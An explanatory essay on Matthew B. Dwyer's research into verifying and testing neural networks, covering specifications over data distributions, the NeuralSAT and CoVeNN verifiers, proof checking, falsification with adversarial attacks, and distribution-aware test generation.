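# Matthew B. Dwyer on what formal methods can guarantee for neural networks

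## Dwyer's position and the question it starts from

Matthew B. Dwyer is a software engineering researcher at the University of Virginia. He works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a precise specification or finding a case where it doesn't. He applied them to ordinary programs for about two decades, then turned to deep neural networks from about 2019. A neural network takes in a vector of numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, and outputs another, such as a steering angle. Its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Dwyer's position in this later work appears to be that a guarantee covers one network, one specification and one set of inputs, and that in practice the specification and the inputs limit the guarantee's worth as much as the prover's power does. This is an interpretation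 of his work, and the wording is not his.

This account of Dwyer's views draws on a mostly technical record of papers, nearly all written with students and colleagues, talk abstracts, and grant titles. His plainest recent statements are two talk abstracts from 2025, in which he asks how engineers can check a neural network before and after they build it into a larger system. He takes no position there on the wider risks of AI.

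### From Java programs to partial evidence

Around 2000 Dwyer worked mainly on model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a system can reach and reports any that breaks a given property. A Java program usually has far too many states for that. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, from 1999 Dwyer worked with John Hatcliff, James Corbett and others on Bandera, a toolset that extracts a small finite model from Java source code for a model checker to explore instead. A model that leaves out detail may behave in ways the program can't, and the checker then reports errors that don't exist. In 2001 Dwyer, Corina Păsăreanu and Willem Visser published a paper on finding feasible counterexamples, which are those the real program can produce. In 2003 he, Păsăreanu and Oksana Tkachuk published a paper on automatically generating environments, which stand in for the rest of the system when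 a component is checked on its own. Without a good environment, the checker wastes time on calls that the rest of the system never makes.

A model checker also needs a property to check. Engineers find properties hard to write because many of the tools expect temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In 1999, Dwyer, George Avrunin and Corbett responded with a catalogue of specification patterns, which are templates for recurring requirements, such as one kind of event always following another. The engineer picks a pattern and fills in the events. In his work on networks, Dwyer faces almost the same two problems of determining which inputs can really occur and writing down what "correct" means.

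The earlier work closest to Dwyer's present position is *Unifying verification and validation techniques* (2010), in which he and Elbaum proposed treating the result of any analysis as "partial evidence". Bousse (2013), who built his doctoral project on the idea, summarises it in *Combining Verification and Validation techniques*. He explains that no analysis can judge a system perfectly, so one should measure how much each covers, in both properties and behaviours. Testing may cover all the properties on a few behaviours. A static analysis, which examines the code without running it, may cover all behaviours for a single property, with some imprecision. Some model checkers cover every property and every behaviour, but only of an abstraction of the system. Dwyer returned to this theme in two keynotes, "Exploiting Partial Success in Applying Automated Formal Methods" in 2010 and "Unifying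 Testing and Analysis through Behavioral Coverage" in 2011.

His doctoral student Elena Sherman then made the idea precise in *A unifying approach to behavioral coverage* (2012), where each analysis concludes that a program has a property under some condition. Combining several such results weakens the condition, ideally until the property holds unconditionally. In her experiments, a diverse set of analyses together reached weaker conditions than the analyses could alone. Dwyer also offers conditional results for networks, but the hope of eliminating the condition has carried over less well. In 2021, the strongest positive result a tool from his group could return was that a property is valid within a stated portion of the inputs.

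### The correctness problem

That tool comes from Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, a 2021 paper of which Dwyer is a co-author, and the paper also contains a compact definition of the question. A correctness problem is a pair, a network N and a specification φ. The network maps n numbers to m numbers. The specification has a precondition φ_X, which picks out the inputs that count, and a postcondition φ_Y, which the outputs must satisfy. The problem is to determine whether

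for all x in Rⁿ: φ_X(x) → φ_Y(N(x)).

If an input fails the precondition, the implication is automatically true, so the property holds for that input whatever the network outputs. Two common kinds of property are robustness, which requires the network to classify all inputs in some region the same way, and reachability, which requires inputs from some region to lead to outputs within a safe range.

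An invented example shows what the different ways of attacking the problem can establish. Suppose a network in a car takes one number, the distance x in metres to an obstacle ahead, and returns a braking force between 0 and 1. The precondition is that x lies between 0 and 10, and the postcondition is that N(x) is at least 0.5. Write r(t) for the larger of t and 0, a standard building block of networks, and suppose that training has produced

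N(x) = 1 − 8 · [ r(x − 7.2) − 2r(x − 7.3) + r(x − 7.4) ].

This network brakes at full force except when the obstacle is about 7.3 metres away. There the force falls to 0.2, and it is below 0.5 for only 7.5 centimetres. The network also brakes at full force when the obstacle is a kilometre away, but the specification doesn't cover that case.

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. If a tester tries every whole metre from 0 to 10 and all eleven tests pass, the tester knows that the property holds at those eleven distances, but any claim about the distances in between is extrapolation.

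Falsification only searches for violations. The simplest falsifier draws distances at random from the range. Each draw has a 0.75% chance of landing in the bad stretch, so a hundred draws miss it about 47% of the time. More sophisticated falsifiers follow the slope of the function towards lower values, but here the function is flat outside the dip, so the slope doesn't help them find it. If the search hits 7.3, it shows that the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the search finds no violation, the property may be true or the search may have missed a violation.

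Verification tries to settle the question for every input that meets the precondition. The function above consists of straight segments with corners at 7.2, 7.3 and 7.4. The lowest value on a straight segment is always at one end, so a verifier need only compute N at the corners and at the two ends of the range, five points in all. It finds N(7.3) = 0.2 and returns "violated". If the engineer narrows the precondition to distances between 0 and 7, the same procedure returns "proved", and the proof covers all the infinitely many numbers in that range. But the number of segments can double with each added neuron, so on a large network the verifier may run out of time and return "unknown", which means it has neither proved nor disproved the property.

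A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. The five-point procedure is both. A faster method computes a range for each r-term separately and then combines the ranges. For distances between 8 and 10, where the braking force is exactly 1 throughout, the three terms lie between 0.8 and 2.8, 0.7 and 2.7, and 0.6 and 2.6. Combining the worst cases as though each term could have its own x shows only that N(x) lies between −31 and 33. The method is sound because the true output always lies inside the computed range, but it is incomplete because here it returns "unknown" for a true property. Completeness is a harder problem for ordinary programs because many interesting properties are undecidable, as Anderson, Pezzè and Young note in their teaching slides on software testing. Networks made of straight pieces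 can in principle be verified completely, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle.

Now suppose that the car's sensor reports distance in steps of half a metre, so it never gives a reading of 7.3. The network brakes at full force on all 21 possible readings from 0 to 10, and testing each one proves the property. The network and the postcondition haven't changed, but the property is false over the earlier inputs and true over these. Which result matters to the passengers depends on the sensor, and a better prover wouldn't help determine that.

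### The data distribution as an implicit precondition

Dwyer made the general version of this point at a University of Virginia seminar in October 2021. The abstract of *Distribution-aware Validation and Verification of Neural Networks* (Dwyer, 2021) starts from what training achieves. Engineers fit a network to a sample from some population of inputs, the data distribution, and obtain a function that is statistically accurate for inputs from that population. Training gives no reason to expect anything in particular for other inputs. Toledo and colleagues go further. They treat the target function as partial, which means that it has a value only for inputs on the distribution, and they say one should regard the network's behaviour off the distribution as undefined. Nearly all possible inputs are off the distribution. For example, almost none of the ways to fill a grid of pixels produces a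 photograph of a road, and the rest mostly look like static.

Dwyer concludes from this that the distribution is "an implicit precondition on the use of the network". Ordinary code has preconditions too. A routine that computes real square roots requires a non-negative argument, and if another part of the program passes it −4, the fault lies with the caller. Engineers who check safety-critical software therefore concentrate on inputs that satisfy the precondition, and Dwyer proposes that they do the same with networks. Testing networks on inputs off the distribution also wastes engineers' time. Toledo and colleagues cite earlier findings that existing test generators produced mostly such inputs. A "fault" on one of them is a false report, which leads engineers to diagnose and repair a problem that would never have occurred in use.

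The last step concerns the inputs that the proof leaves out, such as an image from a camera with mud on its lens. Dwyer writes that in critical software, calls that violate a precondition are "errors that must be mitigated at runtime", so he leaves these inputs for the running system to handle. This too has a precedent in his earlier work. In papers from 2007 and 2008 on what he called residual analysis, he used the results of static analysis to reduce what remained to be checked while the program ran.

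The analogy with ordinary preconditions is good but has two limits. The precondition of a square root, that the input is not negative, fits on one line and any caller can test it, but nobody can write down an equivalent for road images. Toledo and colleagues concede that specifying the feasible inputs accurately is, in general, intractable for such networks, so they learn an approximation from data with a generative model, which produces new inputs resembling its training data. Errors in that model then carry over to any proof over the learned inputs. The second limit is that a number is either negative or not, while inputs can be more or less likely under a distribution. A pedestrian in a carnival costume is rare but real, and someone has to decide whether the precondition includes her.

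Deliberate attacks are a harder case for the argument. An adversary who sticks a carefully designed patch on a road sign may well produce an image off the distribution, and classifying that image as a caller's error doesn't stop it from reaching the network. Safety then depends on whether the running system can recognise such inputs, and the seminar abstract contains no method for that. This doesn't refute the proposal, but it means that a proof restricted to the distribution supports a claim about the whole system only when combined with a working safeguard for inputs outside the distribution.

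Dwyer had already given a keynote under nearly the same title at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in May 2021 (NFM, *Call for (Virtual) Participation*, 2021). On 28 February 2022 he applied the argument to testing in a keynote at SafeAI, a safety workshop of the AI conference AAAI. He argues in the abstract (SafeAI, *Speakers*, 2022) that testers of any software need to know when to stop, and that for critical systems they also need evidence of how thoroughly they have covered the system's possible behaviour. He proposes measuring a set of tests by how well it covers the data distribution. This is recognisably the coverage idea of 2010 and 2011, with the distribution now determining which behaviours are worth counting.

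The titles of his grants show a similar shift. A grant that began in 2019 is called "Rearchitecting Neural Networks for Verification", which suggests changing the network to suit the prover. Titles from 2020 and 2021 are about input distributions, and those from 2022 to 2024 are largely about specifications. Titles are weak evidence, and the topics overlap in time, since Dwyer was still publishing on how to make verifiers scale in 2024. But the shift in emphasis fits what he has said since. In the abstract of a 2025 talk at ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software, he says the chief obstacle to validating a learned model is the difficulty of describing correctness properties over its inputs, which he calls "sparse, high-dimensional, and uninterpretable" (the text is on ETAPS's speaker page, *Matthew B. Dwyer*). His other abstract from that year, for the June keynote *Leveraging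 Latent-space Generative Models for Testing*, is about generated test inputs that satisfy a precondition.

The braking example shows why this difficulty ranks so high. Its precondition was easy to write because the input was already a distance. A camera produces hundreds of thousands of brightness values, and nobody knows how to express "there is an obstacle within ten metres" as a set of inequalities over them. Dwyer's recent work avoids this problem by stating the property over a scene graph, which describes the objects in view and the relations between them, instead of over the pixels.

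## Evidence from proof: how far complete verification reaches

Even with a precise specification, a verifier may run out of time or memory before reaching an answer. Dwyer has worked on this problem mainly with Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University. Most of the difficulty comes from the corners that made the braking function in the previous section hard to check.

### Why the cases multiply

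The networks in this work consist mostly of ReLU neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the function r from the braking example. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the total. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

Suppose a verifier computes that one neuron's total lies between 0.5 and 2 for every input that meets the precondition. The neuron is then stable because it is always active and outputs its total unchanged, so the verifier can treat it as linear. If the total ranges from −1 to 3, the neuron is unstable, outputting its total for some inputs and 0 for others. An exact analysis then has to split into two cases, and each further unstable neuron can double the number of cases. With 30 unstable neurons there are up to 2^30 cases, about 1.07 billion. If the verifier can show that 10 of those neurons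 are actually stable, at most 2^20 cases remain, about 1.05 million. At a thousandth of a second per case, this reduces the maximum running time from about twelve days to about eighteen minutes.

The braking network has three ReLU neurons. For distances between 8 and 10, all three are active, and the network's formula simplifies to exactly 1 once the verifier replaces each r-term with its total. For distances between 0 and 10, all three are unstable, which allows eight combinations of active and inactive neurons, but only four can occur because the neurons switch on in a fixed order as the distance grows. Practical verifiers depend on ruling out many such combinations at once. The general verification problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN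 Verification* that realistic image networks can have tens of thousands of neurons.

### NeuralSAT

The group's main verifier is NeuralSAT. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) built it on the search algorithm used in modern logic solvers, as described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. These solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and they routinely handle very large problems even though the worst case takes exponential time. NeuralSAT gives each neuron a true-or-false variable for whether it is active, then searches for a combination of values that would let the network violate the property being checked.

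The worked example in the paper has two inputs, x between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

a = r(−0.5x + 0.5y + 1), b = r(x + y − 1), output z = −a + b − 1.

The property is that z never exceeds 0, so NeuralSAT looks for an input with z above 0.

1. It first bounds each neuron with a cheap approximation, or abstraction. The total in a lies between −0.5 and 2.5 and the total in b between −4 and 2, so both neurons are unstable. Taking the worst case for each gives z ≤ 1, which doesn't exclude a violation.
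2. It then picks a neuron and guesses its state, here that b is inactive. That makes z equal to −a − 1, which is at most −1, so no violation is possible. NeuralSAT records what it has learned from this conflict: in any violation, b must be active.
3. If b is active, x + y exceeds 1. Since x is at most 1, y must be positive, and the total in a is then above 0.5. So a has become stable and needs no guess.
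4. With both neurons active, z is simply 1.5x + 0.5y − 3. Its largest value over the inputs is −0.5, so the property holds.

The proof took two cases instead of four. On a large network, a learned fact rules out a certain set of states for a small group of neurons, which eliminates every combination that contains that set. In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tried, with 62,464 neurons, the learned facts involved 16 neurons on average, and a fact of that size excluded 2^62,448 combinations. That number overstates the method's benefit, since most of those combinations could presumably never have occurred.

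A search can also go badly because it split on the wrong neurons early. NeuralSAT therefore stops after 300 branches or 50 seconds and restarts with a different order, keeping the facts it has learned. Many standard problems take only seconds, so Duong and colleagues needed harder ones to measure the benefit. They used GDVB, a generator that Dong Xu, David Shriver, Dwyer and Elbaum published in 2020, which systematically varies features of a seed network, such as the number of layers and the neurons per layer. From a small image classifier they generated 42 networks, the largest with 58 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), and kept 60 problems that two leading verifiers couldn't solve within 20 seconds. Restarts raised the number that NeuralSAT solved from 38 to 58. The strongest competing verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved all 60.

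### Getting more neurons to be stable

In step 3 above, a neuron became stable because of a guess about another neuron. VeriStable, the 2024 extension of NeuralSAT, checks for neurons that have become stable in this way. At selected points in the search, it takes up to 64 undecided neurons, with priority for those whose range only just crosses zero, and computes tighter bounds for them with an optimisation solver. If a neuron's tighter range no longer crosses zero, it needs no split on that branch. VeriStable also explores many branches in parallel.

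Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on 51 hard GDVB problems about handwritten-digit classifiers with roughly 700 to 5,100 neurons. The basic version solved 4 problems within the limit of 15 minutes each. It solved 6 with stability detection alone and 14 with parallel search alone. With both, it solved 38, because there are fewer branches to explore and parallel search covers a larger share of them at each step. Adding restarts raised the total to 48, compared with 40 for α,β-CROWN.

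The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weaker than it looks from those numbers. Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or a second rival could solve within 200 seconds, which tilts the set against those two tools. They had also left out 39 problems that no tool could solve. On a broader set of 444 true properties, VeriStable proved 440 and α,β-CROWN proved 432. The ablation is better evidence that stability matters, since it compares versions of one tool on the same problems.

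The GDVB experiments and the standard benchmarks also indicate which features cause verifiers to fail. The total number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of failure. GDVB produced 608 combinations of network and property from the digit classifier, and 518 of them fell within the 200 seconds. The number of inputs matters a great deal. On ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, the verifier nnenum settled all 186 problems. On colour images with 3,072 inputs, it settled 68 of 192. Some tools handle small networks by cutting the input region into pieces, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

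An engineer can also change the network. In *Training for Verification* (2024), Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, including Dwyer, adapted and developed methods that make more neurons stable for the inputs in a specification's precondition. They report that stability rose substantially without compromising accuracy, and that verifiers improved several-fold. This suits someone about to train a network. If a network is already in use, the proof would cover the retrained version, which the engineer would have to deploy instead.

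### What the competition shows

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on common problems under time limits. NeuralSAT came fourth in 2023 and second in 2024. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it came second of seven tools in 2025, with 1,430 points to 1,567 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT settled 2,437 problems, 1,382 with proofs and 1,055 with counterexamples. Duong and Nguyen entered it without Dwyer, though he co-authored the main papers behind it. α,β-CROWN is still improving, and Zhou et al. (2025), in *CLIP-and-Verify*, report up to 96% fewer subproblems in some instances.

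Two benchmarks in the competition's main track include networks with 67 or 68 million parameters, but the networks in one take only two numbers as input, and those in the other take only five. The image classifiers in that track have up to about 7 million parameters and thousands of inputs. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. It was in a separate track that NeuralSAT didn't enter, and its easiest problems concern changes to a single pixel. The benchmark closest to chatbots uses small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

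Many of the image problems concern local robustness, a narrow property that a later section covers. Other problems are closer to engineering requirements. The ACAS Xu properties specify which turning advice the network may give in certain encounters, and a property for an aircraft-maintenance network requires predicted remaining life to move in the right direction as a measurement changes. A controller benchmark requires a safety condition to hold throughout a bounded state space with two to six state variables.

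### Proving a network in pieces

Verifiers for large networks keep their intermediate results in GPU memory, and deep networks exhaust it. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Duong, Shriver and colleagues, including Dwyer, addresses this limit. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN handled image networks of up to nine residual blocks (groups of three layers) but ran out of memory on deeper ones.

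Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts the network into consecutive pieces. It proves that the first piece's outputs stay within certain ranges, then uses those ranges as the precondition for the next piece. If the last piece satisfies the original postcondition, the whole network does. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, an old technique in software verification that is related to the environments Dwyer generated for Java components.

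The hard part is choosing the ranges. In the paper's example, a quick first pass shows that two intermediate values lie within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose to prove the second piece. CoVeNN then samples the first piece and finds values only within ±2 and ±4. Because sampling can't prove these ranges, CoVeNN picks candidate ranges in between, ±3 and ±5, and runs an ordinary verifier to try to prove them. The attempt fails, but the bounds the verifier computes along the way establish ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to prove the second piece and complete the proof.

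In its NeurIPS submission, the group tested seven networks on 20 robustness properties each. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 of the 140 properties, and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11. CoVeNN proved 95 when it used NeuralSAT on the pieces of each network and 59 when it used α,β-CROWN. Without the step that tightens the ranges, it proved 45. The deepest network had 110 layers, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties after cutting it into three. That network has about a million neurons but only 706,000 parameters, so the gain is in depth and memory. The result doesn't show that CoVeNN works on networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

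CoVeNN also gives up completeness. It gives each value its own range, which discards any relation between the values, so the second piece may fail on combinations that the first can never produce. CoVeNN then returns "unknown". It never returns "violated". No tool could settle the other 42 properties.

### Checking the verifier's answer

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer observe in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) that a verifier's "violated" answer comes with an input that anyone can check, but verifiers have usually provided nothing to support a "proved" answer. The leading tools run to about 20,000 lines of code, and a bug in any of them could cause it to report a false property as proved. In the 2025 competition, the organisers counted five of NeuralSAT's results as incorrect or as missing a valid counterexample. One of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, consists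 entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any "proved" answer on it probably indicates a bug.

This second NeurIPS 2025 paper addresses trust in the verifier. It relies on the fact that most leading tools split on neurons in the same way. The verifier writes out its splits as a tree, in which each leaf is a set of neuron states that the verifier has found incompatible with a violation. In the paper's example, the network has four hidden neurons and the tree has four leaves. The first leaf covers the 8 of 16 combinations in which neuron 4 is inactive. The second covers the 4 in which neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. The last two leaves have both of those neurons active and differ on neuron 1. Each covers 2 combinations, because the verifier did not need to split on neuron 3.

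A separate program then makes two checks. It confirms that the tree is well formed, with both states present at every split, so that the leaves cover all cases. For each leaf, it also writes the network, the precondition, the negated postcondition and the neuron states as constraints, and uses an optimisation solver to confirm that they have no solution. The checker is about 800 lines long. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that it significantly outperformed earlier proof checking on 400 problems over 16 networks, the largest with several thousand neurons and millions of parameters.

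An engineer who uses the proof checker no longer has to trust 20,000 lines of verifier code, but still has to trust Gurobi, a large commercial optimisation solver. The paper suggests running several solvers as a safeguard. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a checker for another verifier, Marabou, inside a theorem prover, where they could prove the checker correct. This gives a stronger guarantee for a safety case, but different splitting verifiers can produce the Duong and Dwyer format with little change. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, and such a requirement would make these formats much more useful.

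### What a proof leaves out

A checked proof still concerns a mathematical description of a network and a formula about it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), several of whom build verifiers themselves, argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field has neglected both.

Their first complaint is about VNN-LIB, the standard language for properties. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The language can refer to only one network at a time and has no formally defined meaning. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, also lacks a formally defined meaning, and its documentation describes a basic image-processing operation in a single vague sentence. A power-grid benchmark in the competition supports the complaint about expressiveness. VNN-LIB has no sines and cosines, so the benchmark's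 proposers had to build part of their specification into the network.

In 2021 Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer had already released DNNV, a framework that gives users one interface to many existing verifiers and a property language called DNNP. It meets the practical need for tool support fairly well. Cordeiro and colleagues object that DNNP lacks strong typing, which could catch errors such as an image of the wrong dimensions before verification starts, and they favour newer languages that have it. Dwyer's work does not resolve what the network file means, since even the proof checker reads the network from ONNX.

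Cordeiro and colleagues agree with Dwyer that specifications should cover only inputs from the data distribution. They note that the usual substitute for this distribution is a small region around each training example. Dwyer's group instead uses a learned model, as the next section explains.

Dwyer's proof work is most vulnerable to the objection that the verified network may differ from the deployed one. Verifiers generally reason about real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. When they rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT's incorrect results rose from 5 to 17. The extra 12 were properties it had reported as proved. These violations lie exactly at the boundary of what the property allows. Rounding errors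 of that size would rarely matter to a driver, but a proof is supposed to exclude every violation.

Sometimes the verified network differs from the real system by much more than rounding. In a database lookup benchmark, the real system uses a tree of several small networks, with a switch that chooses among them. Verifiers couldn't conveniently handle the switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about that network doesn't apply to the original system.

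Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related gap between the network and the program around it, which turns real objects into vectors and the network's outputs into decisions. Assume-guarantee reasoning seems a natural way to connect a proof about the network with one about that program, but CoVeNN applies it only between the network's layers.

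## Evidence from counterexamples and tests

When a verifier runs out of time on a false property, the engineer learns nothing, even if a violating input would have been easy to find. Dwyer and his colleagues therefore pair proof with falsification, and they took most of their falsifiers from machine-learning research on adversarial attacks. An attack starts from an image and adjusts its pixels in small steps, following the slope of the network's output, until the network assigns a different class. This only requires running the network and computing slopes, so it works on networks far too large for a verifier. But an attack searches only for a change of class, so it can refute local robustness, which requires all images near a given one to receive the same class, but can't search for a steering angle that is too sharp.

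### Turning a violation into a change of class

In 2021 Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer removed that restriction with a tool called DNNF, described in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. Their example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. It takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to hit something. The property requires S to be between −5 and 5 degrees whenever P is at most 0.1. The precondition allows any image, meaning any 40,000 numbers between 0 and 1.

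1. DNNF negates the property. A violation is an image for which P is at most 0.1 and S is outside the permitted range.
2. It splits the negation into cases, here S below −5 and S above 5, and searches each one separately.
3. For each case it adds two layers to the end of the network. When S is below −5, these layers compute r(P − 0.1) + r(S + 5), where r again replaces negative numbers with 0. The sum is 0 only if both conditions for a violation hold. (DNNF shifts the limit by the smallest representable amount, so that exactly −5 doesn't count.)
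4. It treats the sum as the score for a class called "no violation" and a constant 0 as the score for "violation", with ties going to "violation".

If DroNet outputs P = 0.05 and S = 2, the sum is 7 and the class is "no violation". With P = 0.3 and S = −12, the sum is 0.2 and the class is still "no violation", because the property permits sharp turns when a collision is likely. With P = 0.05 and S = −12, the sum is 0 and the class changes to "violation". An ordinary attack on the extended network therefore searches for violations of the steering property.

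Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when none of the extended networks can output "violation". Verifiers can therefore use the same translation, as DNNV's *Property Reduction* documentation describes. The property has to consist of linear inequalities. Of the 17 existing benchmarks they surveyed, 16 met this requirement, and the exception concerned a cruise control system's behaviour over time.

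They then gave six falsifiers (five attacks and a tool that mutates inputs at random) and five verifiers an hour per problem. On 100 problems about two networks that steer a car, the verifiers found 33 violations. The falsifiers found the same 33 and 49 more. On DroNet, two of the attacks each found violations of all ten properties tested, and the verifiers found none.

The DroNet result is weak evidence about proof in general, because no verifier in the study supported DroNet's layer-skipping connections, and later verifiers do. The car networks make a fairer comparison. On the smaller one, with 10,277 neurons, the verifier Neurify refuted 33 of 50 properties and timed out on the rest. On the larger one, with 82,669 neurons, it ran out of memory before refuting any. The falsifiers' median time rose from 20.2 seconds on the smaller network to 20.7 on the larger.

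No single falsifier was reliable. The DeepFool attack found 44 violations on the smaller car network but none on the larger one. The random tool did better than the other falsifiers on aircraft networks with five inputs but found no violations on car networks with 30,000. Shriver and colleagues recommend running several falsifiers in parallel, alongside a verifier.

### Counterexamples from a learned distribution

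The images reported as violating DroNet's properties look like static. If the data distribution is an implicit precondition, as Dwyer argues, they are not true violations. In response, Toledo and colleagues developed DFV, a method that restricts the search for violations to images that a generative model can produce.

Their main choice of model is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of d numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes these latent numbers towards a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that random Gaussian numbers fed to the decoder produce new images. DFV keeps only the decoder, M, and connects its output to the input of the network N. With no further precondition, the problem becomes whether

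for all z in [−c, c]^d: φ_Y(N(M(z))).

The tool analyzes one ordinary network with d inputs. If it finds a violating z, the decoder turns z into an image that an engineer can look at.

The study used seven tools, two networks and 93 distribution models. One network classifies small pictures of clothing. A typical property requires that when the answer is "sneaker", the score for "sandal" is closer than the score for "shirt" to the score for "sneaker". Each tool ran five times on each of 20 properties, for 100 runs per tool. Toledo and colleagues cut the decoder to two latent numbers and 24 hidden neurons, and set c to 3, so that every verifier could run.

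The attacks did well. PGD, which repeats its search from random starting points, found violations in 71 runs, down from 85 without the decoder, and many of the images now resembled boots or trousers. The verifiers mostly failed to finish. Toledo and colleagues report in their appendix that Neurify timed out in 93 runs and VeriNet in 98, compared with 40 and 51 without the decoder. Some of that increase may reflect the loss of violations that were easy to find among images of static. The third verifier, nnenum, found 64 violations and crashed 11 times. In the main paper, Toledo and colleagues count its other 25 results as proofs, but their appendix lists 25 as "unknown" and none as proved. Even if the main paper's count is right, 25 proofs on 20 properties must include repeated runs, so they may cover as few as five properties. The evidence that DFV helps prove properties, as opposed to falsifying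 them, is therefore weak.

For DroNet, Toledo and colleagues used PGD alone because the verifiers couldn't handle networks of that size. Without a distribution model, PGD found a violation in all 50 runs. With a VAE it found 28, spread over six of the ten properties. With a generative adversarial network, whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, it found 9, over two properties. The new counterexamples contain roads, trees and horizons, which makes them far more useful to an engineer than static, but what the engineer learns depends heavily on the generator used.

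To measure realism, Toledo and colleagues checked how closely a reference VAE could reconstruct each counterexample. On DroNet, the similarity was never above 0.11 without a distribution model and never below 0.42 with one. The difference is large, but the reference VAE was trained on the same images as the generators and could have the same weaknesses. On the clothing pictures, DFV's counterexamples tended to score higher than the median real picture. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples belong to the distribution, but it could also mean that decoders produce bland pictures, which are easy to reconstruct.

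### What five standard deviations cover

Toledo and colleagues write that setting c to 5 amounts to verifying 99.99994% of the distribution. This is correct for a single latent number, since a standard Gaussian value lies between −5 and 5 with that probability. For more dimensions, the figure depends on the shape of the region. The tools check a hypercube, in which each of the d numbers must lie between −5 and 5, so the one-dimensional probability must be raised to the power d. That gives about 99.994% for d = 100 and about 99.97% for the 512 dimensions of the DroNet models. In the experiment that included verifiers, with d = 2 and c = 3, the figure was 99.5%.

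The figure is nearly right for the hypercube, but Toledo and colleagues attach it to a ball, meaning all points within distance 5 of the centre. They treat the hypercube as a substitute for the ball because the tools accept only linear constraints. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance of a random point from the centre is the sum of 100 squared Gaussian values. Each square averages 1, so a typical point is about 10 from the centre, and the chance of one falling within 5 is roughly 1 in 10^15.

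In 100 dimensions, the hypercube's corners are 50 away from the centre, five times as far as a typical point from the Gaussian, and a falsifier may search there. Including the corners doesn't weaken a proof, but a counterexample found in one could be as irrelevant as static. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) treat the geometry more carefully. A high-dimensional Gaussian concentrates in a thin shell, and they compute the shell's inner and outer radii from the share of the distribution that the engineer wants to cover. In 100 dimensions, a shell with radii of about 8 and 12 holds 99% of the distribution.

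These percentages describe the decoder's inputs, not how much of the world its generated images cover. In a later study, *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) calculated the share of held-out images that had a generated image close to them, using an image-recognition network to measure closeness. The share was 90% for their generator of airport runways and 27% for their generator of road scenes from a driving simulator. DFV used different models, but a proof over 99.99% of the latent space of such a road generator could still miss most of the road images, and the coverage figure wouldn't show it.

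### Which tests count

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) measured how many generated tests are irrelevant in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They ran three published test generators on eight networks that classify digits, and used a VAE to judge whether each generated image was valid. On average, 42% were invalid. DeepConcolic produced no valid tests. DeepXplore's rate of invalid tests on handwritten digits depended on how it altered the image, ranging from under 1% in its "blackout" setting to over 90% in its "occlusion" setting. A separate group, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), also report in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* that generators without a validity check often produce invalid inputs.

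Invalid tests distort neuron coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly exercises the error-handling code. A network has no separate part for handling errors, so an image of static can activate the same neurons as an image of a real digit. On one small network, adding invalid tests raised coverage from 69% to 81%. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore end up collecting invalid tests.

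To remedy this, Dola and colleagues added the VAE's validity score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises. The change produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for photographed house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

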